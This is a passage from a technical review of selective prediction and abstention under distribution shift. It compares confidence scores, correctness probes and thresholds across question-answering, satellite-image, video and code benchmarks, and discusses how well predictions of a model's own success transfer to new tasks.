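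Besides NewsQA, Kamath and colleagues tested their SQuAD-trained BERT model on four other unfamiliar collections: TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. In all of them the answer is a stretch of text in a given passage, but the passages and questions differ a lot. TriviaQA and SearchQA use web snippets, for example, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. The model's accuracy on the five collections ranged from 18% (SearchQA) to 48% (TriviaQA), compared with 81% on SQuAD.

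Each experiment used two of the five collections. One supplied the new questions that the system would receive in use. The other supplied unfamiliar examples that the developers already had, because practice with one kind of unfamiliar question might help with another. The results below are averages over all 20 ordered pairs. Every test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from the first collection.

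The researchers compared MaxProb with the random forest that predicts whether an answer is correct. They trained one version of the forest on 3,200 SQuAD questions and another on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the developers' collection. They also tried using that collection to train BERT itself, keeping MaxProb as the score.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
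|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with BERT also trained on another collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Correctness predictor, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Correctness predictor, SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With perfect ranking, the model could have answered about 75% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy, because it was right on about 60% of them and 60% divided by 80% is 75%. On SQuAD alone, it could have answered every question, since its accuracy there was already above 80%.

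MaxProb fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. Part of this gap arose because MaxProb was too low on SQuAD. BERT was trained with only one acceptable answer per question, while the test accepts several. When the test also accepted only one answer, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other collections.

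When MaxProb's accepted answers were 80% accurate overall, they were right 92% of the time on SQuAD questions and 58% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Users who got an answer to an unfamiliar question therefore faced an error rate of 42%, about twice the 20% that the developers had chosen.

The better predictor barely changed this. The reported shares imply that MaxProb answered roughly 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the new ones. The predictor trained on two collections answered about 76% of the SQuAD questions and 36% of the new ones, and 60% of its answers to the new ones were right. So nearly all of the eight-point gain in coverage came from familiar questions. MaxProb had deferred these because a threshold strict enough to block errors on unfamiliar questions also blocked many correct answers to familiar ones.

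Kamath and colleagues then varied the mixture from all SQuAD to all new questions. The predictor's advantage over MaxProb was largest in the middle and close to zero at both ends. We would expect this if MaxProb ranks answers about equally well within each kind of question, but its scores aren't comparable between the two kinds. In that case, a system that could tell the two kinds apart might do nearly as well using MaxProb with a separate threshold for each. It would still need some checked answers to unfamiliar questions to set their threshold.

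When the data was all familiar or all unfamiliar, this particular predictor, with its seven simple inputs, added little to MaxProb. Both could still be far from a perfect ranking. An old threshold can also fail once all the traffic is unfamiliar, because a score of 0.6 then corresponds to 45% accuracy instead of 80%.

Recognising unfamiliar questions and deferring all of them works poorly. The researchers trained the same kind of random forest, with the same inputs and data, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that prediction as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, ten percentage points below MaxProb.

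How well the correctness predictor worked depended on which unfamiliar data the developers had. Examples from TriviaQA helped with SearchQA and vice versa, probably because both use web snippets. No collection helped much with HotpotQA. The predictor also relied on passage length, which varies between collections, and its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without that input. The predictor therefore suits developers who can foresee roughly what the new inputs will look like. Developers who already have examples of the actual new data can do better by training the question-answering model on them, which beat training a predictor in the same experiments.

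The measured losses are probably somewhat too high. Of 100 confident errors inspected on TriviaQA, 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly longer or shorter versions of the expected text, as were 34 of 100 on HotpotQA. The BERT model tested is also outdated for question answering, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

### Measuring the loss as a gap

Rabanser and Papernot's selective-classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is a system's shortfall from a perfect ranking at coverage $c$. For MaxProb in the experiment above, the gap at 48.2% coverage is 20 percentage points, since there would have been no errors at that coverage with a perfect ranking. Adding up the gap over all coverages gives the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which was 0.109 for MaxProb and 0.088 for the better predictor.

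Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

$$
\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}
$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the ambiguity of the accepted cases. If competent pathologists would disagree about a slide, no model can be sure of matching its label.
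- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the amount by which the model falls short of the best possible predictor on those cases, for example because it is too small.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It compares the accepted cases with the equally large set on which the model is most likely to be right.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is sampling error from a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so four times as many cases halve it.
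- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers practical imperfections, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The shift term overlaps with the first three terms, which are defined for any distribution, including the target one. If someone measures those three on target data, they already include most of the damage from shift, such as a worse ranking. The separate term is useful when someone has measured the others on source data and wants to know how much worse things could get. Rabanser and Papernot also point out that the terms interact, since a more capable model often ranks its answers better.

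The size of the gap depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of cases and the system accepts cases in random order. Its accuracy is then $a$ at every coverage, and the total gap is

$$
\int_0^a (1-a)\,dc + \int_a^1 \left(\frac{a}{c} - a\right) dc = a \ln \frac{1}{a}
$$

If a model with accuracy $a$ ranks its answers randomly, the gap is $a\ln(1/a)$, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%. So the gap can grow several times larger under shift just because the model makes more mistakes. Dividing the measured gap by $a\ln(1/a)$ roughly corrects for this, giving 0% for a perfect ranking and 100% for a random one. For MaxProb on the mixed questions, the ratio is about 36%.

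The correction changes how some of the results should be read. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on the exam questions of MMLU. The gap was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. The larger model was also more accurate (74.5% against 59.6%), and the ratios are nearly the same, at 37% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller. The higher accuracy is therefore enough to explain the smaller gap, without the larger model being better at selection.

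A second comparison still holds after the correction. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Random ordering gives a gap of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the confidence scores were not much better than chance on these questions. If users start asking more ambiguous questions, a system could lose most of the benefit of its threshold, even if the subjects stay the same.

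Lower accuracy may also explain some of the wider gaps that Rabanser and Papernot found under distribution shift, on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption and on tissue slides from a new hospital. They plot the curves without reporting totals, so it is hard to tell how much of the widening it explains.

Selective prediction could lose a lot on the slides. In the benchmark that Koh and colleagues built from them, a standard model was right 93.2% of the time at familiar hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. With those accuracies, the gap for random order rises from 0.07 to 0.25. But the model is still right on 70% of the new slides, so a good ranking could still pick out many correct predictions. Koh and colleagues suggest passing low-confidence slides to pathologists, reasoning that a model may stay accurate on the cases closest to its training data. They cite several studies in which abstention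 improved accuracy under shift, and others in which developers struggled to keep the abstention rate where they wanted it.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report both accuracy and total gaps for image classifiers under three kinds of corruption. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, among them Clay, Prithvi, TerraMind and two versions of OlmoEarth. Seven were general image models, such as ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny, and one was a baseline with no learned features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of four labelled scene datasets.

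They then added simulated clouds and their shadows, sensor noise, or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity. The mildest clouds covered about a fifth of the image and the most severe covered all of it. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Noise reduced accuracy more, to 15% at the third level and 8% at the fifth. Blur reduced it least, to 47% at the fifth level.

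To test deferral, Lehmann and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy rose on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased. It became slightly negative for the baseline under cloud, and for OlmoEarth's base version, TerraMind and DOFA under noise. In those cases, the models were right slightly more often on the images with the lowest confidence than on the others, so deferring those images lowered accuracy on the rest.

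Part of the decline was unavoidable because the largest possible gain from deferral shrinks as accuracy falls. If accuracy $a$ is at most 90%, deferring the best possible 10% of images raises it to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. That is 9.3 percentage points for clean images but 1.7 points at the worst level of cloud. The table gives this maximum and compares the measured gaps with those for random order. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracy, and accuracy varies between encoders and collections.

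| Images | Accuracy | Measured gap | Gap for random order | Ratio | Largest possible gain from deferring 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% | 9.3 points |
| Blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% | 5.2 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% | 1.7 points |

The measured gap hardly changes between the third and fifth levels of cloud, but the ratio rises from about half to about 70%. So the ranking worsened gradually, and by more than the raw gaps show. Under the most severe blur, where more than half of the answers were wrong, ranking by confidence still gave more than half of the improvement over random order that a perfect ranking would have given.

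Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't avoid confident errors. That seems right for heavy cloud and noise but too strong for blur. Their main test also defers a fixed 10% of images, so the threshold changes with the data. When 85% of answers are wrong, deferring only 10% can't help much, however good the confidence scores are. A deployed system would more likely keep its old threshold and defer more than 10% once confidence fell.

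But confidence fell far too little for a fixed threshold to solve the problem. At the worst level of cloud, the average calibration error across the 16 encoders was about 50 percentage points, almost all of it overconfidence. With accuracy at 15%, this implies an average confidence of roughly 65%. On clean images, average confidence was close to the accuracy of 84%, so confidence dropped by about a fifth while accuracy dropped by more than four fifths.

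Calibration on clean images was a poor guide to calibration under cloud, where the encoders differed widely. The satellite and general encoders had almost the same calibration error on clean images (0.034 and 0.038), but at the third level of cloud, the error was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the general ones. Across all 16 encoders, the rank correlation between calibration on clean images and calibration at that cloud level was 0.07, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from tests on clean images about which encoder to trust in bad weather.

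Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders are overconfident because their internal representations change less when an image degrades, so the linear classifier receives nearly the same input and its confidence barely changes. At the most severe level, averaged over the three corruptions, the similarity between clean and corrupted representations was 0.71 for the satellite encoders and 0.40 for the general ones, where 1 means no change in their overall arrangement. The explanation fits most of the encoders, but the evidence is correlational, and Panopticon is an exception. This satellite encoder had stable representations, yet it was the least overconfident of all the encoders on the images whose representations had changed most.

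### Videos with two thirds of the frames removed

Coverage can also fall while a confidence threshold keeps the error rate steady. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that handles images and text, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames from each video and later only 6. Each time, it picked one of five answers and stated its confidence from 0 to 1.

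| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate with a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Ortiz regards this as a failure because the model lost two thirds of its visual evidence, but its average confidence fell by only 3% and its median stayed at 0.9. In Ortiz's view, confidence should have fallen much more.

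For deferral, confidence needs to follow accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed because six frames were usually enough to answer the question. Removing the others lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and average confidence by a similar 2.8 points. The threshold worked as intended, keeping the error rate among accepted answers at 9%. Even Ortiz's example of overconfidence fits this reading. With six frames, the model gave a wrong answer about how one dog holds another down, but its confidence dropped from 1.00 to 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have caught the error.

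The loss is in coverage instead. The system accepted 161 answers, down from 191, and the number of correct answers it returned fell from 173 to 146. In both conditions, about half of the answers it withheld were correct.

Although the overall error rate was stable, error rates moved in opposite directions on two types of question. On questions about the order of events, coverage fell from 53% to 40% and errors among accepted answers fell from 17% to 7.5%, so the threshold had in effect become stricter. On questions about what a scene contains, coverage stayed at 81% and errors rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. That rise is only from 6 wrong answers to 11, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, monitoring coverage would not have revealed it.

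A second set of runs, in which Ortiz used the probabilities that the model assigned to the five options, gives better evidence of overconfidence. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average top probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from the second half, accuracy fell to 78.7% and the average top probability didn't fall. But these drops in accuracy amount to only 11 to 15 questions out of 300, and they come from a single model that newer ones have since replaced.

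### Differences between kinds of shift

In each of these experiments, the average over all accepted answers hid large differences in error rate between groups. Confidence usually moved in the same direction as accuracy, but often by less. The effect on a system that abstains depended on what had changed in the inputs.

When new kinds of question were mixed with familiar ones, the main problem was that the same confidence score meant a different chance of being correct for each. Knowing a question's source could recover part of the loss, and the correctness predictor partly inferred the source from passage length. When all the questions were of one kind, the same predictor had almost no advantage. It would presumably also help little when every input has shifted, as when all of a satellite operator's images become cloudy.

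Corruption damaged the confidence ranking, and the damage grew with severity. It also removed the information that the label depends on. Nobody can identify land use through complete cloud cover, so the only good policy there is to defer every image. A rule that defers a fixed share of images can't do that, and a fixed threshold does it only if confidence falls below the threshold on every image. Removing video frames usually left the information needed to answer the question, so the system mostly lost coverage.

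The move to a new hospital is the most realistic of these shifts and the hardest to interpret. Accuracy fell and the gap widened, but without the totals it is unclear whether a pathologist reviewing the least confident slides would catch most of the errors. None of these experiments isolated label shift or concept shift, so they don't estimate the loss from either.

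## Do language models' predictions of their own success carry over to new tasks?

Language models' predictions of their own success carry over to new tasks only partly. Developers can train a small classifier to predict, from a language model's internal numbers, whether the model will get a question right. These predictions are often good on questions from the dataset the classifier was trained on, and much worse on others. They carried over well between two sets of mathematics problems and between several kinds of short factual question, but across unrelated domains they were only slightly better than guessing. Learned abstention can be even more fragile. One model abstained on almost every question, but answered almost every question after a single sentence was added to the prompt.

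### Reading a prediction from the hidden state

Each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. To train one, developers run the model on questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each question and record whether the model answered correctly. They then fit the probe to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was correct, leaving the model unchanged.

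If the probe uses the last token of the question, its prediction is available before the model answers, so a system can defer without generating an answer first. Some routers choose among models this way. If the probe uses a token at the end of the answer, its prediction can also draw on what the model wrote.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest linear probes. They averaged the hidden states of the questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the direction from one average to the other:

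$$
w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}
$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and the score $s(h)$ is how far a new hidden state $h$ lies along the direction $w$. Many other studies fit the weights with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability.

Within a single collection of tasks, a probe can predict a model's success very well. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The probe used the 2,560 hidden-state values at the last token of the prompt. Di Cicco trained it on a random 80% of the tasks, tested it on the rest and repeated this 50 times. The average AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe might have relied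 partly on length. But the AUROC was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed everything that length could linearly explain from each of the 2,560 values.

A random split can't test transfer to new tasks, because it puts the same mix of tasks in the training and test sets. A score that only separates easy tasks from hard ones can have a high AUROC on every such split and still be useless on a new collection where all the tasks are hard. Di Cicco's control rules out one such shortcut, prompt length, but a collection can contain many others.

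### A new benchmark or programming language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested transfer directly in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem, then asked each model whether its own programs were correct. This gives two things to predict: whether a program passes its tests, and whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on it is right. A system that writes code needs the first prediction to decide when to defer, and an automated code reviewer needs the second.

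They compared six predictors, none of which requires running the program:

- Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its yes or no.
- The probe is a logistic regression on the full hidden state at the point where the model gives its verdict.
- LAT uses the direction that best captures the difference between passing and failing programs for the same problem.
- The value probe is restricted to a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, the researchers copied pieces of the hidden state from one run of the model into another and looked for the piece that changed the verdict.
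- Counterfactual simulation copies that part into 16 other runs and measures how consistently they adopt the verdict.
- EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several programs for one problem.

Four of the six apply to verdicts. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over three splits of the problems. LCB (LiveCodeBench) has algorithmic puzzles, and BCB (BigCodeBench) has practical tasks that use software libraries. "LCB → BCB" means training on LCB and testing on BCB. The last two columns use LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java.

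| Model | Predictor of verdict correctness | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| | Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| | Value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
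| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| | Probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| | Value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

No predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably between the benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained predictors scored below 0.5 on BigCodeBench after training on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.56 to 0.64 after training on BigCodeBench itself. After training on BigCodeBench, the probe was near chance on LiveCodeBench, while the value probe did slightly better than confidence. For gpt-oss, verdicts on BigCodeBench were hard to predict even after training on that benchmark, so the low scores there are weak evidence about transfer. The evidence is clearer on LiveCodeBench, where the probe scored 0.829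 after training on that benchmark but 0.476 after training on BigCodeBench.

This may be partly because a "yes" from Qwen3-Coder is much less reliable on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench. The acceptance and pass rates that Campos and colleagues report imply that its "yes" verdicts were right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 46% on BigCodeBench, while its "no" verdicts were right about 74% of the time on both. A predictor that learned on LiveCodeBench to rate a firm "yes" as reliable would then rate the wrong verdicts highly on BigCodeBench.

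Scores fell less when the tasks were in a new programming language. The probe's score fell by about 0.1 for both models. The value probe's score fell by only 0.03 for Qwen3-Coder, and on average it was 0.04 higher than that of the best predictor that didn't use the copying technique. The value probe had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better:

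| Model | Predictor of program correctness | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| | Probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| | LAT | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.839 | 0.644 | 0.635 | 0.813 | 0.848 | 0.806 |
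| | Value probe | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| | Probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| | LAT | 0.767 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.676 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.780 | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.724 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| | Value probe | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

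Most of the drop from 0.844 to 0.656 for Qwen3-Coder's probe comes from BigCodeBench being harder to predict, since even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 there. However, plain confidence did about as well. It needs almost no fitting, so it lost almost nothing when the benchmark or language changed. With a new language, Qwen3-Coder's best trained predictors kept a lead of about 0.05 over confidence, but none of gpt-oss's had a statistically significant lead.

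The predictors worked largely by recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, did as well on familiar languages as one that used the finished program (0.891 against 0.886). When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method. Such predictors are poor at choosing the best of ten programs. They are more useful for deferral, because a problem's difficulty is itself a good reason to pass it on. But they would probably lose much of their value if a shift left only problems of similar difficulty.

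EigenScore was no better than chance (0.504) at predicting which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve, even though it needs no correctness labels and so cannot overfit to them.

### Six domains, and some transfers below chance

Predictions worsened more when the task changed more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied neurons whose activity predicts a model's wrong answers. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons were enough for good predictions on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, then trained a logistic regression that keeps only a few neurons. They repeated this for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six domains, and tested every classifier on every domain. The table shows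 the average AUROC across the models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
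| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. All five models showed the gap, which ranged from 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini.

Some individual transfers scored far below chance. A classifier trained on Nemotron-4B's answers about code scored 0.21 on its moral judgements, so it usually rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the classifier may have learned to detect which label the model was about to give, since both tasks ask for a choice between two labels. If the model overuses one label on the first task and the other on the second, such a classifier would tend to rate right answers on the second task as more suspect than wrong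 ones.

Chance may also explain some of the extreme values, because a few tests had as few as 26 answers. With 13 right and 13 wrong answers, a score with no predictive value falls outside 0.27 to 0.73 about one time in twenty. The average gap is much more reliable than any single value. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off or amplified them, the rate of wrong answers changed by less than one percentage point, so the neurons mark errors but show no sign of causing them.

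### Does closeness of task explain the difference?

The best evidence of successful transfer comes from mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small two-layer neural network, to estimate at every token of a written solution whether the final answer would be right, so that a system could abandon hopeless attempts early. They trained it on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and tested it on OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems, and then did the reverse. In both directions it beat every baseline, including ones trained on the target problems. On OlympiadBench, the probe trained on GSM8K came close to one trained on OlympiadBench itself. The two sets differ a lot in difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 88% of GSM8K problems and 43% of OlympiadBench problems, and Phi-3-mini on 87% and 16%.

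Predictions of success also carried over between types of short factual question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won an Olympic event. The probe beat both the model's stated confidence and classifiers that used only the text of the question. It beat the best of these by 10 to 22 AUROC points for birth years and 4 to 15 for Olympic winners. It led by even more on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but it was near chance on GSM8K. So transfer probably depends on whether a model answers a question in one step or several, rather than on whether the question is about facts or numbers.

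Much of this evidence fits the idea that predictions transfer better between similar tasks. Moving to the same kind of problem in a new programming language lowered predictive performance by about 0.1, moving between two sets of mathematics problems lowered it little, and moving to unrelated domains removed most of the signal. But it is easy to call two tasks similar after the transfer has succeeded. LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench both ask for Python programs, yet verdict predictors failed to transfer between them. Law and science seem less alike, but the two transfers between them were the best in the table above, at 0.698 and 0.722, while the other 28 averaged 0.55. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both domains require structured logical reasoning. However, these were also the only two of the six domains in which the model chose among several written answers, so the shared format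 may be the reason instead.

Studies of the directions themselves also point to task-specific signals. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be difference-of-means directions for two tasks, with an angle $\theta$ between them. If a developer uses the probe from task A on task B, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is

$$
\frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert} = \lVert w_B\rVert \cos\theta
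$$

A probe trained on task B would have a gap of $\lVert w_B\rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of that gap that remains when the probe comes from another task. If the cosine is negative, incorrect answers score higher on average than correct ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) measured correctness directions in five models for science questions, school biology and a test of common misconceptions. No cosine between tasks was above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that even the best combination of directions from other tasks did worse than a probe trained on the target task.

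Transfer also depends on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the signal for most factual tasks appeared in early to middle layers, and the signal for arithmetic appeared much later. A developer who picks the best layer for trivia may therefore miss the signal for arithmetic. A linear probe may also be too simple when the model reasons at length. With gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network. This difference might partly explain why the probe of Davidov and colleagues transferred so well, as might its ability to follow the attempt as it unfolded.

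Transfer between the same datasets also varies by model, so the closeness of the datasets can't fully explain it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes among three datasets and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the margin was 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 after transfer. For a Gemma model and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than the constant guess. Accuracy depends on a probe's cut-off as well as its ranking, so some of the failures may come from a cut-off that didn't suit the new dataset.

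### Thresholds moved between factual tasks

When a deployed system moves to a new task, its confidence threshold has to carry over as well as its ranking of answers by confidence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested this on long answers. Its system splits an answer into single claims, asks the model for its confidence in each, and either removes low-confidence claims or makes them vaguer, for example by replacing an exact birth date with the year. The researchers chose thresholds to meet various target error rates on LongFact, a set of questions from 38 subject areas, and then applied them unchanged to FactScore, which asks for biographies. Averaged over five models, the error rate on FactScore stayed broadly near the targets but was worse than on LongFact.

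This is encouraging, though the two tasks are fairly similar. Both ask for long factual text, and the researchers checked the claims in both against Wikipedia. The result is also an average over five models, so the threshold could have failed for one of them.

Thresholds carried over less well between two sets of short questions that look even more alike. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones. The confidence score was P(True), the probability a model gives to "correct" when asked whether an answer is right. Moon used checked answers from one set to convert P(True) into an estimated chance of being right, then applied the conversion to the other set.

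With the conversion from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. Under the experiment's scoring rule, it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The conversion from PopQA made the system too cautious on TriviaQA, but with a threshold of 0.5 the system still did better than the model did when asked to choose for itself whether to answer or abstain.

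Differences in difficulty can explain the asymmetry, since language models tend to be most overconfident on hard tasks. Goren and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their models made more errors on FactScore. Davidov and colleagues' success with competition problems is also compatible with it, because that success mainly shows that the ranking of solutions carried over from easy to hard problems.

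### One added sentence

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to apply the threshold itself. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns $t$. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. The training used 2,276 trivia questions, with $t$ at 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, a value not used in training, the model answered 1% of the test questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the model answered 93–94%.

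The questions and the scoring rule were the same, and a request for brevity doesn't affect whether the model knows the answer. This covariate shift is ordinary, since a developer might add such a line to tidy up the display. Training with four values of $t$ instead of two made the model follow the threshold more consistently, but the extra line still raised coverage to 93%.

Models without this training were also sensitive to wording. With $t$ at 0.75, the 12 model versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made them abstain more, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Two paraphrases of the scoring rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

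Such a jump in coverage could have serious consequences, because the models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when Moon told them never to abstain. A threshold outside the model avoids part of the problem, because the model no longer decides whether to abstain. But the score still comes from a prompt, so changing that prompt could change the score too.

### Asking the model for its chance of success

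Using a model's stated confidence requires no probe or training data, so no learned direction has to carry over to a new task. But stated confidence can still become less well calibrated on the new task, and worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

Researchers have trained models to predict their own knowledge since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The paper introduced P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is correct, and P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a trained component of the model estimates before seeing any proposed answer. P(IK) partly generalised to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them.

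Later tests of models without special training also found some ranking ability but poor calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally didn't rank them better, except within the Claude family.

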